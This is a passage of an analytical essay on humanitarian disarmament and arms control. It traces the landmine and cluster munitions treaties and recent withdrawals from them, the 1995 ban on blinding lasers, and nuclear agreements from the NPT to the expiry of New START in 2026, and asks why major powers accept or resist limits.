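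Events since then have given some support to each side. The big holders have faced no binding limit on cluster munitions as such, and Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine. But the American government had already set itself a similar limit in a 2008 policy, which from 2019 would have barred munitions with a failure rate above one per cent. In 2017 the first Trump administration postponed that ban indefinitely, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). A protocol would have been harder to drop than a policy, but its long transition period would have left time for the same reversal.

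### Conduct outside the treaties

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change the behaviour of powerful states that reject it. Once most governments accept a rule as law, they also judge outsiders by it, and an outsider must either adjust or keep justifying itself. Bower's main example for mines is the United States, which never joined the Ottawa treaty but came to follow much of it. Amnesty International USA made a similar observation in 2020, when every other NATO member belonged to the treaty.

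The record on trade and production supports Bower's argument. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, and before the recent withdrawals only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with this fall in production, a virtual end to transfers and the destruction of more than 55 million mines. That is partly a judgement about causes, and Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign. Congress had banned American exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, some American commanders complained that their own scattered mines had put their troops at risk. So some of the American restraint predated the treaty and came from the early campaign or from military experience.

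The record on cluster munitions is more divided. Eighteen countries have stopped making them, and all except Argentina joined the treaty, according to UN News (2025). Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German edition of the Cluster Munition Monitor's main findings, lists another eighteen that still make them or reserve the right to, none of which is a party. Production therefore follows membership closely, but this does not show that the treaty caused countries to stop, because those ready to stop were also the most likely to join. The clearest effect on a company in a country outside the treaty was on Textron, the last American manufacturer, which ended production in 2016 and blamed falling orders and a political climate that made export approvals hard to get.

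Parties to the treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions, and Handicap International reports no allegation that any party has used cluster munitions since 2008. Non-parties have continued to use them. Human Rights Watch (2026) names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than in the year before, according to MAG (2026). At least 927 of these casualties were in Ukraine, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party to the treaty.

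Landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84 per cent were civilians. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the latest Landmine Monitor, reports 1,891 of these casualties in Myanmar, which is outside the treaty and where both the army and its opponents lay mines. The Monitor's researchers also found new use by Russia, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in a dozen countries. Few governments still lay new mines, but one of them, Ukraine, is a party to the treaty.

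Governments outside the cluster munitions treaty sometimes appeal to the norm against these weapons when they are the victims. Israel and Cambodia protested at the alleged use of cluster munitions against them (ICBL-CMC, 2025). In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran for firing an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition" at Israel, though American forces keep their own stocks.

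The United States last used cluster munitions in 2009, in Yemen, a year after officials had called them essential. Stigma may partly explain the restraint since then, but American forces spent most of those years fighting insurgents, against whom a weapon meant for tank columns and artillery batteries is of little use. The Pentagon has kept the capability, and in September 2025 it agreed to buy new cluster munitions from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer in a three-year deal worth at least 210 million dollars. Three months later the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty. Only Russia joined it in voting against, while 138 states, including 25 non-parties, voted in favour.

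American policy on landmines has changed with almost every president since the treaty opened for signature.

| Year | President | Rule on using anti-personnel mines | Position on the Ottawa treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | End use outside Korea by 2003 | Join by 2006 if substitutes are ready |
| 2004 | Bush | No persistent mines after 2010; no geographic limit on others | Will not join |
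| 2014 | Obama | Only in Korea; no new production or purchases | Join eventually |
| 2020 | Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances | No plan to join |
| 2022 | Biden | Only in Korea | Join eventually |
| 2025 | Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere, on a commander's authority | No plan to join |

Persistent mines are those that do not destroy or disable themselves. Just Security, a legal and policy site, reported in 2014 that the Obama government promised to pursue solutions "diligently" so that the United States could one day join the treaty. In 2020 the Trump White House cancelled the limit on using mines outside Korea, arguing that it could put American troops at a severe disadvantage. The treaty gave Democratic presidents a goal to work towards, which is the effect Bower describes, but it did not stop their successors from reversing their policies.

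The present rules come from a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed on 2 December 2025. The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, removed every geographic limit on mines. Regional commanders may approve their use when they judge it necessary in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The services may destroy only old mines that are unsafe or do not work. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim one remains in force until he signs it. He appears not to have done so by early December 2026.

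After the change, American forces still may not use persistent mines, and every mine, including those laid by hand, must be built to destroy itself within 30 days. This is stricter than the 1996 CCW rules, which allow long-lived mines in fenced and guarded minefields. The Bush administration adopted the commitment against persistent mines in 2004, and every later administration has kept it. The United States therefore gave up the cheap mines that poor countries also use and kept the advanced ones, which supports the critical theorists more than it supports Bower.

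In March 2026, photographs from a village near Shiraz, in southern Iran, showed American anti-tank mines of the type that the Gator system drops. Washington had tried to protect the same weapon in 1997. Four munitions experts identified the mines for a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which described this as apparently the first American use of landmines in more than two decades. The Ottawa treaty does not ban anti-tank mines, and TRT World noted that the pictures showed no anti-personnel mines. But Gator normally scatters both types, and Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), a letter to Hegseth, asked whether American forces had dropped both.

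### Setbacks since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the first large war between European armies since the two treaties took effect. In July 2023 President Biden approved cluster munitions for Ukraine, whose gunners were firing ordinary shells faster than Western factories could replace them. By October 2024 the United States had announced at least seven such transfers, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* (2025). Ordinary shells are the main substitute for cluster shells, and when they ran short, the American government supplied a stigmatised weapon it had been reluctant to send.

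Some of these shipments went through Germany, which is a party to the cluster treaty. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of another plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through private companies, including a group of companies in Bulgaria, which is also a party. Article 21 allows parties to work with non-parties in military operations but does not mention transit, and parties disagree about whether they may let another state's cluster munitions cross their territory. Critics see this as a way for members to help supply a weapon they have renounced.

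Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, saying it needed every available means of defence against Russia. JURIST reports that 47 countries condemned the decision. The treaty's secretariat was milder. Its paper for the September 2026 review conference listed the withdrawal among "growing challenges", beside slower accessions, and described it as an exercise of national sovereignty (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). Vanuatu joined six months after Lithuania left, so the treaty again has 112 parties.

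More states withdrew from the landmine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) dates all five exits to 2026, but the Baltic exits took effect in 2025. Abramson calls this the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty had 166 parties before the exits and, with Lebanon joining, now has 162.

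Finland shows how a state's reliance on a weapon can change. It stayed out of the treaty for more than a decade, paid for substitutes, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. In October 2026 it announced plans to buy a million new ones, all made in Finland, for 100 million euros, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, attributes the reversal mainly to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine. It also cites political change in the United States and Finland, and Finland's economy and population.

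The reliance version of the claim concerns major powers, but its logic also fits Finland, which joined the treaty once it had substitutes for mines and left when it stopped trusting those substitutes. Downs and colleagues would expect this too, since the treaty became deeper for Finland when an invasion seemed possible, and the penalty for leaving was only criticism. Poland also plans to make mines, and together the two countries intend to produce millions, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Norm theory explains these cases less well. Finnish soldiers and officials had lived under the ban for thirteen years, yet the government could abandon it within a year when the threat grew.

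However, fear of Russia does not explain every decision. Norway also borders Russia, but its government chose to stay in the treaty. Lebanon, which has repeatedly been at war with Israel, joined while the five were leaving. NATO membership does not determine a country's choice either. In 2020 the United States was the only ally outside the treaty, and now there are six.

The other parties reacted cautiously at their December 2025 meeting, expressing "regret" over the withdrawals and calling them a setback. New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American countries, objected that this wording did not reflect the damage. The parties may have feared that harsher language would push more states out, but a mild response also makes it easier for the next government to leave.

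Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the exit clause a state at war remains bound until the fighting ends. In November 2024 the Biden government agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines to slow Russian assaults (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing. The other parties rejected this at their December meeting, saying that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". In their view Ukraine is still bound, and any anti-personnel mine it lays is a breach. The wartime exit rule, which Washington opposed in 1997, has kept Ukraine in the treaty but has not stopped its forces from using mines.

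## Blinding lasers, banned with the major powers' consent

The major powers stayed out of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, but they accepted a ban on lasers built to blind. In 1995 the United States and China each had a portable laser that could destroy a soldier's eyesight. The American one was about to enter production and the Chinese one was on sale. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council nevertheless joined the protocol the CCW's parties adopted that October. France and China consented to it in 1998, Britain and Russia in 1999, and the United States in 2009.

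The eye focuses visible and near-infrared laser light on a tiny spot on the retina, which makes the light about 100,000 times more intense. The resulting burns and bleeding can immediately destroy useful vision, and doctors cannot repair the damage. Binoculars and gun sights gather more light, which makes the injury worse.

### The campaign for a ban

The military analyst Arkin (1995) reports in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* that Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested governments opposed the text and most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

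American military lawyers considered blinding soldiers with lasers lawful. The ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988) reproduces an opinion by the US Army's chief lawyer, who reasoned that a laser wound was no worse than those from bullets and shell fragments, which also blind soldiers and often kill them. He added that a ban would be inconsistent because it would forbid aiming a laser at a soldier walking ten metres from a tank, while a soldier riding on the tank could still lawfully lose his sight to a laser range-finder aimed at it.

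The ICRC answered the first argument with four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, reports that conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the soldiers they hit, and that half of the wounded return to duty within fifty days. Soldiers blinded by a laser do not return to duty. Lasers would not necessarily spare lives either, because a blinded soldier is an easy target for ordinary fire. Doswald-Beck responds to the supposed inconsistency by pointing out that the law already separates intended from incidental harm. Attackers may not aim at civilians, but a strike on a military target that kills civilians is not always illegal.

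Governments called the 1995 review conference of the CCW to tighten the rules on landmines, and Sweden had to press them to leave room for a new protocol on blinding lasers. By January 1995 at least 25 states, including Russia, supported one. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. In February President Clinton told members of Congress that the subject might distract negotiators from landmines.

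### The American and Chinese lasers

Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites estimates that the United States had spent more than 400 million dollars on tactical laser weapons, without bringing one into full service. American troops took two types to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. The most advanced of the American weapons, the Laser Countermeasure System, was mounted on an M16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). The Army described it as a weapon against optical sensors and planned to buy about 2,500.

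In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered its ZM-87 "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. In its sales leaflet, Norinco promised "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. It claimed the 33-kilogram weapon could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and the eye of someone using a magnifying sight at up to five kilometres. Doswald-Beck thinks the ZM-87 and the American rifle helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer dismiss the weapons as a distant prospect.

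In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, many previously unknown to the public. In July, 51 members of Congress urged the defence secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding. On 31 August the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first laser rifles, but the next day Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and announced support for negotiations. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol, his deputy cancelled the rifle.

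The conference worked by consensus, so China could have blocked the protocol. China had not stated a position beforehand, but on 26 September its delegate said it was ready to negotiate. It later objected that a German draft was too weak, because the draft would not have covered a soldier who blinded enemies on his own initiative. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. This was its only new agreement, since the landmine talks had broken down.

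### What the protocol allows

Perry's words "specifically designed" became the basis of Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). In Vienna, the French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let a state escape the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second purpose. The Americans said they meant to include weapons with several functions. At the ICRC's urging, delegates wrote this into the text, so the ban covers any laser designed to blind permanently, even if that is only one of its combat functions.

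| Laser or use | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Parties may not use or transfer it, but may make and keep it |
| Range-finder or target designator | Lawful, with precautions against blinding people |
| Dazzler, meant to impair sight temporarily | Lawful if permanent blinding is not one of its intended functions |
| Laser aimed at cameras and other sensors | Lawful, even if it incidentally blinds someone |
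| Laser designed only to blind people looking through binoculars or sights | Outside Article 1, but its lawfulness is disputed |

The last row shows the largest gap. "Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, so Arkin concludes that people using optical equipment have no protection under the letter of the law. Doswald-Beck replies that the exemption for incidental blinding cannot apply here, because a laser passes through binoculars without harming them and the injury to the user is therefore deliberate. She is right about the exemption, but that does not extend Article 1 to lasers designed to blind people using such equipment. A state wanting to use one would have to defend it under the general rule against unnecessary suffering.

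Dazzlers raise a similar problem, because a laser that dazzles at one distance can blind at a shorter one. Whether a dazzler is legal therefore depends on what its designers intended, which outsiders can rarely prove.

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four others objected that this would require verification, for which there was no time. The chairman doubted that a production ban could work without intrusive inspections. Austria proposed that parties at least consult one another about compliance, but delegates ran out of time for that too.

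### Why the major powers agreed

The best explanation for the agreement is that no major power relied on these weapons. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers, and Jan Lodal, a Pentagon policy official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Lodal said this after the policy changed and may have been justifying the decision. Evidence from before the change is more convincing. In July 1995, after two decades of research, the Army acknowledged that it had not yet developed tactics or doctrine for laser weapons. The Marine Corps did want a laser, but ranked it fourteenth among 29 types of equipment needed for close combat.

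*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) adds that blinding lasers had many substitutes. Like a rifle, a blinding laser needs a clear line of sight to its target, and it can only reach enemies that other direct-fire weapons can also reach. Its operator also gets little indication of whether the shot hit.

Perry called other military lasers "absolutely vital to our modern military", and American and British delegates rejected wording that might expose a soldier to war crimes charges for blinding someone with a range-finder. Germany replied that soldiers were more likely to be victims of blinding lasers than defendants. Negotiators settled on requiring states to take "all feasible precautions", such as training. The United States gave up a laser it could do without but protected the ones it needed, as both the reliance version of the claim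 and the critical theorists would predict.

The United States opposed any protocol on blinding lasers in January 1995 but supported one in September. Its low reliance on the weapon does not explain the timing, because the weapon was no more useful in January than in September. Between those months, Human Rights Watch published its findings, Congress intervened, Norinco advertised its laser and the conference drew near. Campaigners made the Pentagon willing to renounce a weapon it could already do without.

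Fear of being attacked with lasers also played a part. Advanced armies use binoculars and sights constantly, which makes their soldiers especially vulnerable, and goggles protect only against known wavelengths. Pentagon officials expected "rogue states" to buy the ZM-87. The Japanese cult Aum Supreme Truth, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had allegedly planned to attack a police headquarters with a laser. But the same fear led the Marine Corps to request a laser. Such fear gives a government reason to support a ban only if it expects the ban to restrain others. Terrorists would not feel bound by one, though a prohibition on transfers could make the weapons harder for them to obtain.

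Horror at the injury helped the ICRC win allies. The cover of its 1994 brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, showed soldiers blinded by gas. But horror alone was not enough. Fire causes terrible wounds too, yet the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons leaves armies free to use them against soldiers away from civilians. Armies had a use for incendiaries that they did not have for blinding lasers. Watts notes that incendiaries can reach into bunkers and caves as few other weapons can.

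### Banning a weapon before armies use it

Timing helped the 1995 ban because no army had trained units around blinding lasers and no large industry depended on them. Governments had earlier been indifferent because the weapons were new. By the time the ZM-87 and the American rifle appeared, the threat had become believable, but armies could still do without the weapons.

An ICRC press release, in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield. But the 1899 declaration against gas shells also came before the weapon was deployed, and Britain had fitted the Laser Dazzle Sight to warships in the early 1980s, though it later withdrew it. Even so, blinding lasers were rare enough in 1995 to compare with other weapons that governments restricted early.

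The 1868 ban on small explosive bullets has mostly held, although at first it bound its nineteen parties only in wars among themselves. That left Britain free to use such bullets in colonial wars. In 1899 critics used the 1868 ban to argue against the expanding "dum-dum" bullets that Britain was making in India. Britain resisted a ban on dum-dum bullets but accepted it in 1907.

Attempts to restrict bombing from the air failed. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, because the technique was inaccurate and seemed of little use. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy were making progress in aviation and opposed renewal. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban but now wanted to renew it because aircraft threatened its naval supremacy. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane over Libya in 1911, and in the Second World War both sides bombed cities.

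These cases and that of gas shells are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that banning a weapon early offers little protection if the weapon later proves valuable. States kept the ban on explosive bullets, which they could do without, but abandoned the ban on bombing once aircraft improved. The ban on gas shells failed in the First World War, the first time it was tested.

Defenders of early bans answer that even a failed ban gives later negotiators something to build on. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France felt it had to justify the raid by saying the factories made poison gas. The idea that bombing needs legal limits survived both world wars, and in 1977 states adopted detailed treaty rules protecting civilians from air attack. That benefit came too late for the civilians bombed in the meantime. Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite the laser protocol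 as a precedent, but their opponents dispute that it is one.

### Conduct since 1995

The protocol mainly recorded a decision the United States had already made, partly under pressure from the approaching conference. Washington also went further than the text required. The Pentagon cancelled the laser rifle even though a 1994 Army legal review had found that a ban on lasers intended solely to blind would not affect it. In November 1995 an Army lawyer argued that the protocol prohibited only mass blinding and left soldiers free to blind individuals. Two members of Congress protested, and Perry rejected that reading in May 1996. He also said the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

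The Chinese case is better evidence that the ban changed behaviour, because Norinco had a blinding laser, the ZM-87, for sale. Doswald-Beck reported in 1996 that Norinco appeared to have withdrawn it from the market. Some had probably been exported by then. In 2003 American officials suspected that North Korea, which has not joined the protocol, had aimed a ZM-87 at two American helicopters. The protocol does not forbid keeping such lasers, so a Chinese stockpile would not breach it.

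No party is publicly known to have adopted blinding as a method of war since 1995. But states have repeatedly pointed lasers at one another's crews outside war:

- In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen.
- Australia in 2022 and Germany in 2025 accused Chinese warships of aiming lasers at their aircraft.
- In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coastguard laser had temporarily blinded sailors on one of its ships.
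- In November 2025 Britain accused a Russian ship of directing lasers at the pilots of a patrol aircraft.

China denied the accusations in the Djibouti and German cases, and said its coastguard had used harmless devices to measure distance and speed. Even if true, the accusations do not clearly show violations, because the CCW applies to armed conflict and a laser meant to dazzle is lawful under the protocol. Other agreements cover these encounters. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use lasers in peacetime in ways that could harm each other's personnel, but Peters counts four incidents that October and November, before the agreement took effect.

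Even if the ban was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, it probably prevented a trade in portable blinding weapons, which two countries were close to supplying. The powerful lasers that armies and navies are now introducing to burn through drones will be a harder test. Their stray or reflected light can blind people well beyond the target, but the protocol permits these weapons because they are not designed to blind. Protecting people nearby depends on each state's precautions, and the protocol provides no inspectors to check them.

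## Nuclear weapons and the limits that leave their holders armed

None of the major powers thinks it can do without nuclear weapons, though all of them could do without blinding lasers in 1995, and no treaty has made any of them disarm. They have still accepted a good deal of regulation. The world's stockpile has fallen from a peak of 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. More than 180 states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

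Governments tried abolition first. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its few bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm before inspections began. Forty years later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, quotes Gromyko in the magazine Asterisk.

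### The bargain of 1968

By early 1963 four states had nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Sweden, Canada and Australia were among a dozen others that had considered building them or started work. Neither superpower wanted more nuclear states. On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the disarmament committee in Geneva submitted a draft treaty, and a cable in the National Security Archive's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* told American embassies to seek support for it at the highest suitable level of government. The General Assembly endorsed the final text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, according to the roll call published by the IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites). France, India, Brazil and Argentina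 were among the 21 that abstained.

UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date fixed the list as the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which qualified by a little over two years. India first tested in 1974, Pakistan first tested in 1998, and Israel built its first bomb in secret in 1967. These three states remain outside the treaty and could join only as states without nuclear weapons, which would mean disarming.

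Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Every other party must refuse such weapons and let the IAEA inspect all its civilian nuclear material, duties the five do not have. In return, all parties may develop nuclear energy, and Article VI commits each of them "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspections or penalties. Any of the five can also block an amendment, because amendments need the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

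Power explains most of the treaty's text. Two rivals who agreed on little else wrote rules that preserved their own arsenals and restricted everyone else's, as realists and critical theorists would both predict. Power does not explain why so many states signed. A government with no plans for a bomb gains security when inspectors visit its neighbour. When the treaty came up for extension in 1995, a majority of the parties could have limited the extension to a fixed period. The parties instead made the treaty permanent and gave up their best means of pressing the five to disarm.

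### Enforcing it on allies and rivals

Robichaud calls the early Non-Proliferation Treaty "more signal than barrier". France and China did not join until 1992, and several states with active weapons programmes also stayed out. Pressure from the two superpowers provided much of the restraint that the treaty's text could not.

The United States and the Soviet Union began by keeping their own allies from getting the bomb. Washington offered allies protection on condition that they did without nuclear weapons, and Moscow suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. South Korea began a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials threatened to reconsider the whole alliance, and Seoul cancelled the plant in January 1976. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who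 had been spying for the CIA defected, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down its nuclear weapons research.

India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, led exporting countries to draw up a list of items they would sell only under IAEA inspection. It also led a group that included both superpowers to set common guidelines for sensitive exports. Membership of the treaty rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty. The IAEA then wrote a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access but binds only the 140 or so states that have accepted it.

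States have used force as a last resort. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty whose facilities were under IAEA safeguards. The two countries attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. The June 2025 strikes also damaged the inspection system, because the IAEA lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium afterwards.

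The powers have been much less strict with useful friends. The United States resumed aid to Pakistan in the 1980s, while Pakistan was building a bomb, because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Washington has long tolerated Israel's arsenal, and in 2008 it persuaded the other nuclear exporters to exempt India from their ban on nuclear trade with states outside the treaty. The powers have also failed to stop some programmes they opposed. In 1963 American diplomats sounded out Khrushchev about stopping China's programme, but he was not interested, and China tested a bomb the next year. North Korea built its weapons despite UN sanctions.

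Coercion therefore explains which states get punished better than it explains why most never tried to build a bomb. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against one, and that the norm against acquiring the bomb may matter more than security guarantees, export controls or threats. Sweden, for example, had the skills, had done much of the research and belonged to no alliance, but it abandoned its programme in the 1960s, partly because the bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. Statisticians dispute how much credit the treaty itself deserves.

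### Test bans

The first limits the holders accepted were on testing. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific showered islanders and a Japanese fishing crew with radioactive dust, and protests against fallout spread around the world. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

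The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and Khrushchev offered three. Each side could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this division. The treaty did a lot for public health but little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China still needed atmospheric tests and refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

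The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion. France and China each completed a final series of tests that year before signing, as the reliance version predicts. The American case fits less neatly. Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, before the weapons laboratories had developed the simulations meant to replace tests, but President Clinton accepted a complete ban only in 1995, after scientific advisers reported that the laboratories could maintain the arsenal without explosions. The ban also favours experienced holders, because a newcomer that accepted it could never collect data comparable to what the United States had from more than a thousand tests.

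The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counts nine that have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. That restraint may not last, because the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020 and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

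### Caps, cuts and inspectors

The first US-Soviet agreement on missile numbers, in 1972, froze launchers but did not limit warheads. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew without breaking the agreement. They began agreeing to real cuts in 1987, when they also agreed to let in each other's inspectors.

| Agreement | Limit on each side | Cuts | Checks | How it ended |
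|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers frozen at roughly existing numbers | None | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| INF treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles destroyed | Visits to bases and destruction sites; for 13 years, inspectors stationed outside one factory in each country | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
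| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, under the treaty's counting rules | From more than 10,000 warheads each | Twelve kinds of inspection; exchange of missile test data | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers, including those not deployed | Modest: Russia was already below the warhead limit in 2011 | 18 short-notice inspections a year; data exchanges twice a year | Expired in February 2026 |

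Under the INF treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, partly because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military. Another reason was fear of a mistake. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes, which left Soviet commanders little time to check whether a warning was genuine.

Fear also drove one of the largest reductions, which took place without a treaty. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on its ships. He worried that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of thousands of small warheads. Gorbachev responded within days with similar promises, and neither side allowed inspections. A government interested only in advantage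 would have pressed its rival then. However, the Warsaw Pact had just dissolved and American forces had little remaining use for nuclear artillery in Germany, so reduced reliance on these weapons could also explain the decision.

The United States and Russia worked together to get Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to hand over the Soviet weapons on their soil in return for economic aid and security assurances. The three joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 despite having given it one of those assurances.

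The superpowers agreed most easily on measures that let them keep all their weapons. They set up a direct communications link in 1963, because messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to warn each other of accidental launches.

None of the cuts threatened either side's ability to destroy the other. The START treaties limited long-range weapons but did not require the two governments to dismantle the warheads they removed from missiles, so both kept thousands in reserve. The rivals' interest in keeping their power therefore limited how far they would cut, while cost and fear of accidents help explain why they made cuts.

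### The end of the last US-Russian treaty

New START's limits survived for almost six years without inspections. Both governments suspended visits in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russian participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the numerical limits. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, reports in *The Aftermath* that the State Department found no large breach afterwards, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Each side had planned its forces around the limits, and satellites and other intelligence gave each some view of the other's arsenal.

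In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but gave no formal answer. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without an agreed limit for the first time since 1972. Trump posted that American experts should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) is skeptical of this proposal because earlier promises of talks came to nothing.

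China was the main American objection to a simple extension. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, nearly three times the 2020 figure, and expects it to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. American planners say that limits set for one rival make little sense when the United States must deter two. China says it will not join disarmament talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Each position is reasonable for the state that holds it, but together they leave no obvious warhead limit that all three could accept, a difficulty that a two-player bargaining model misses.

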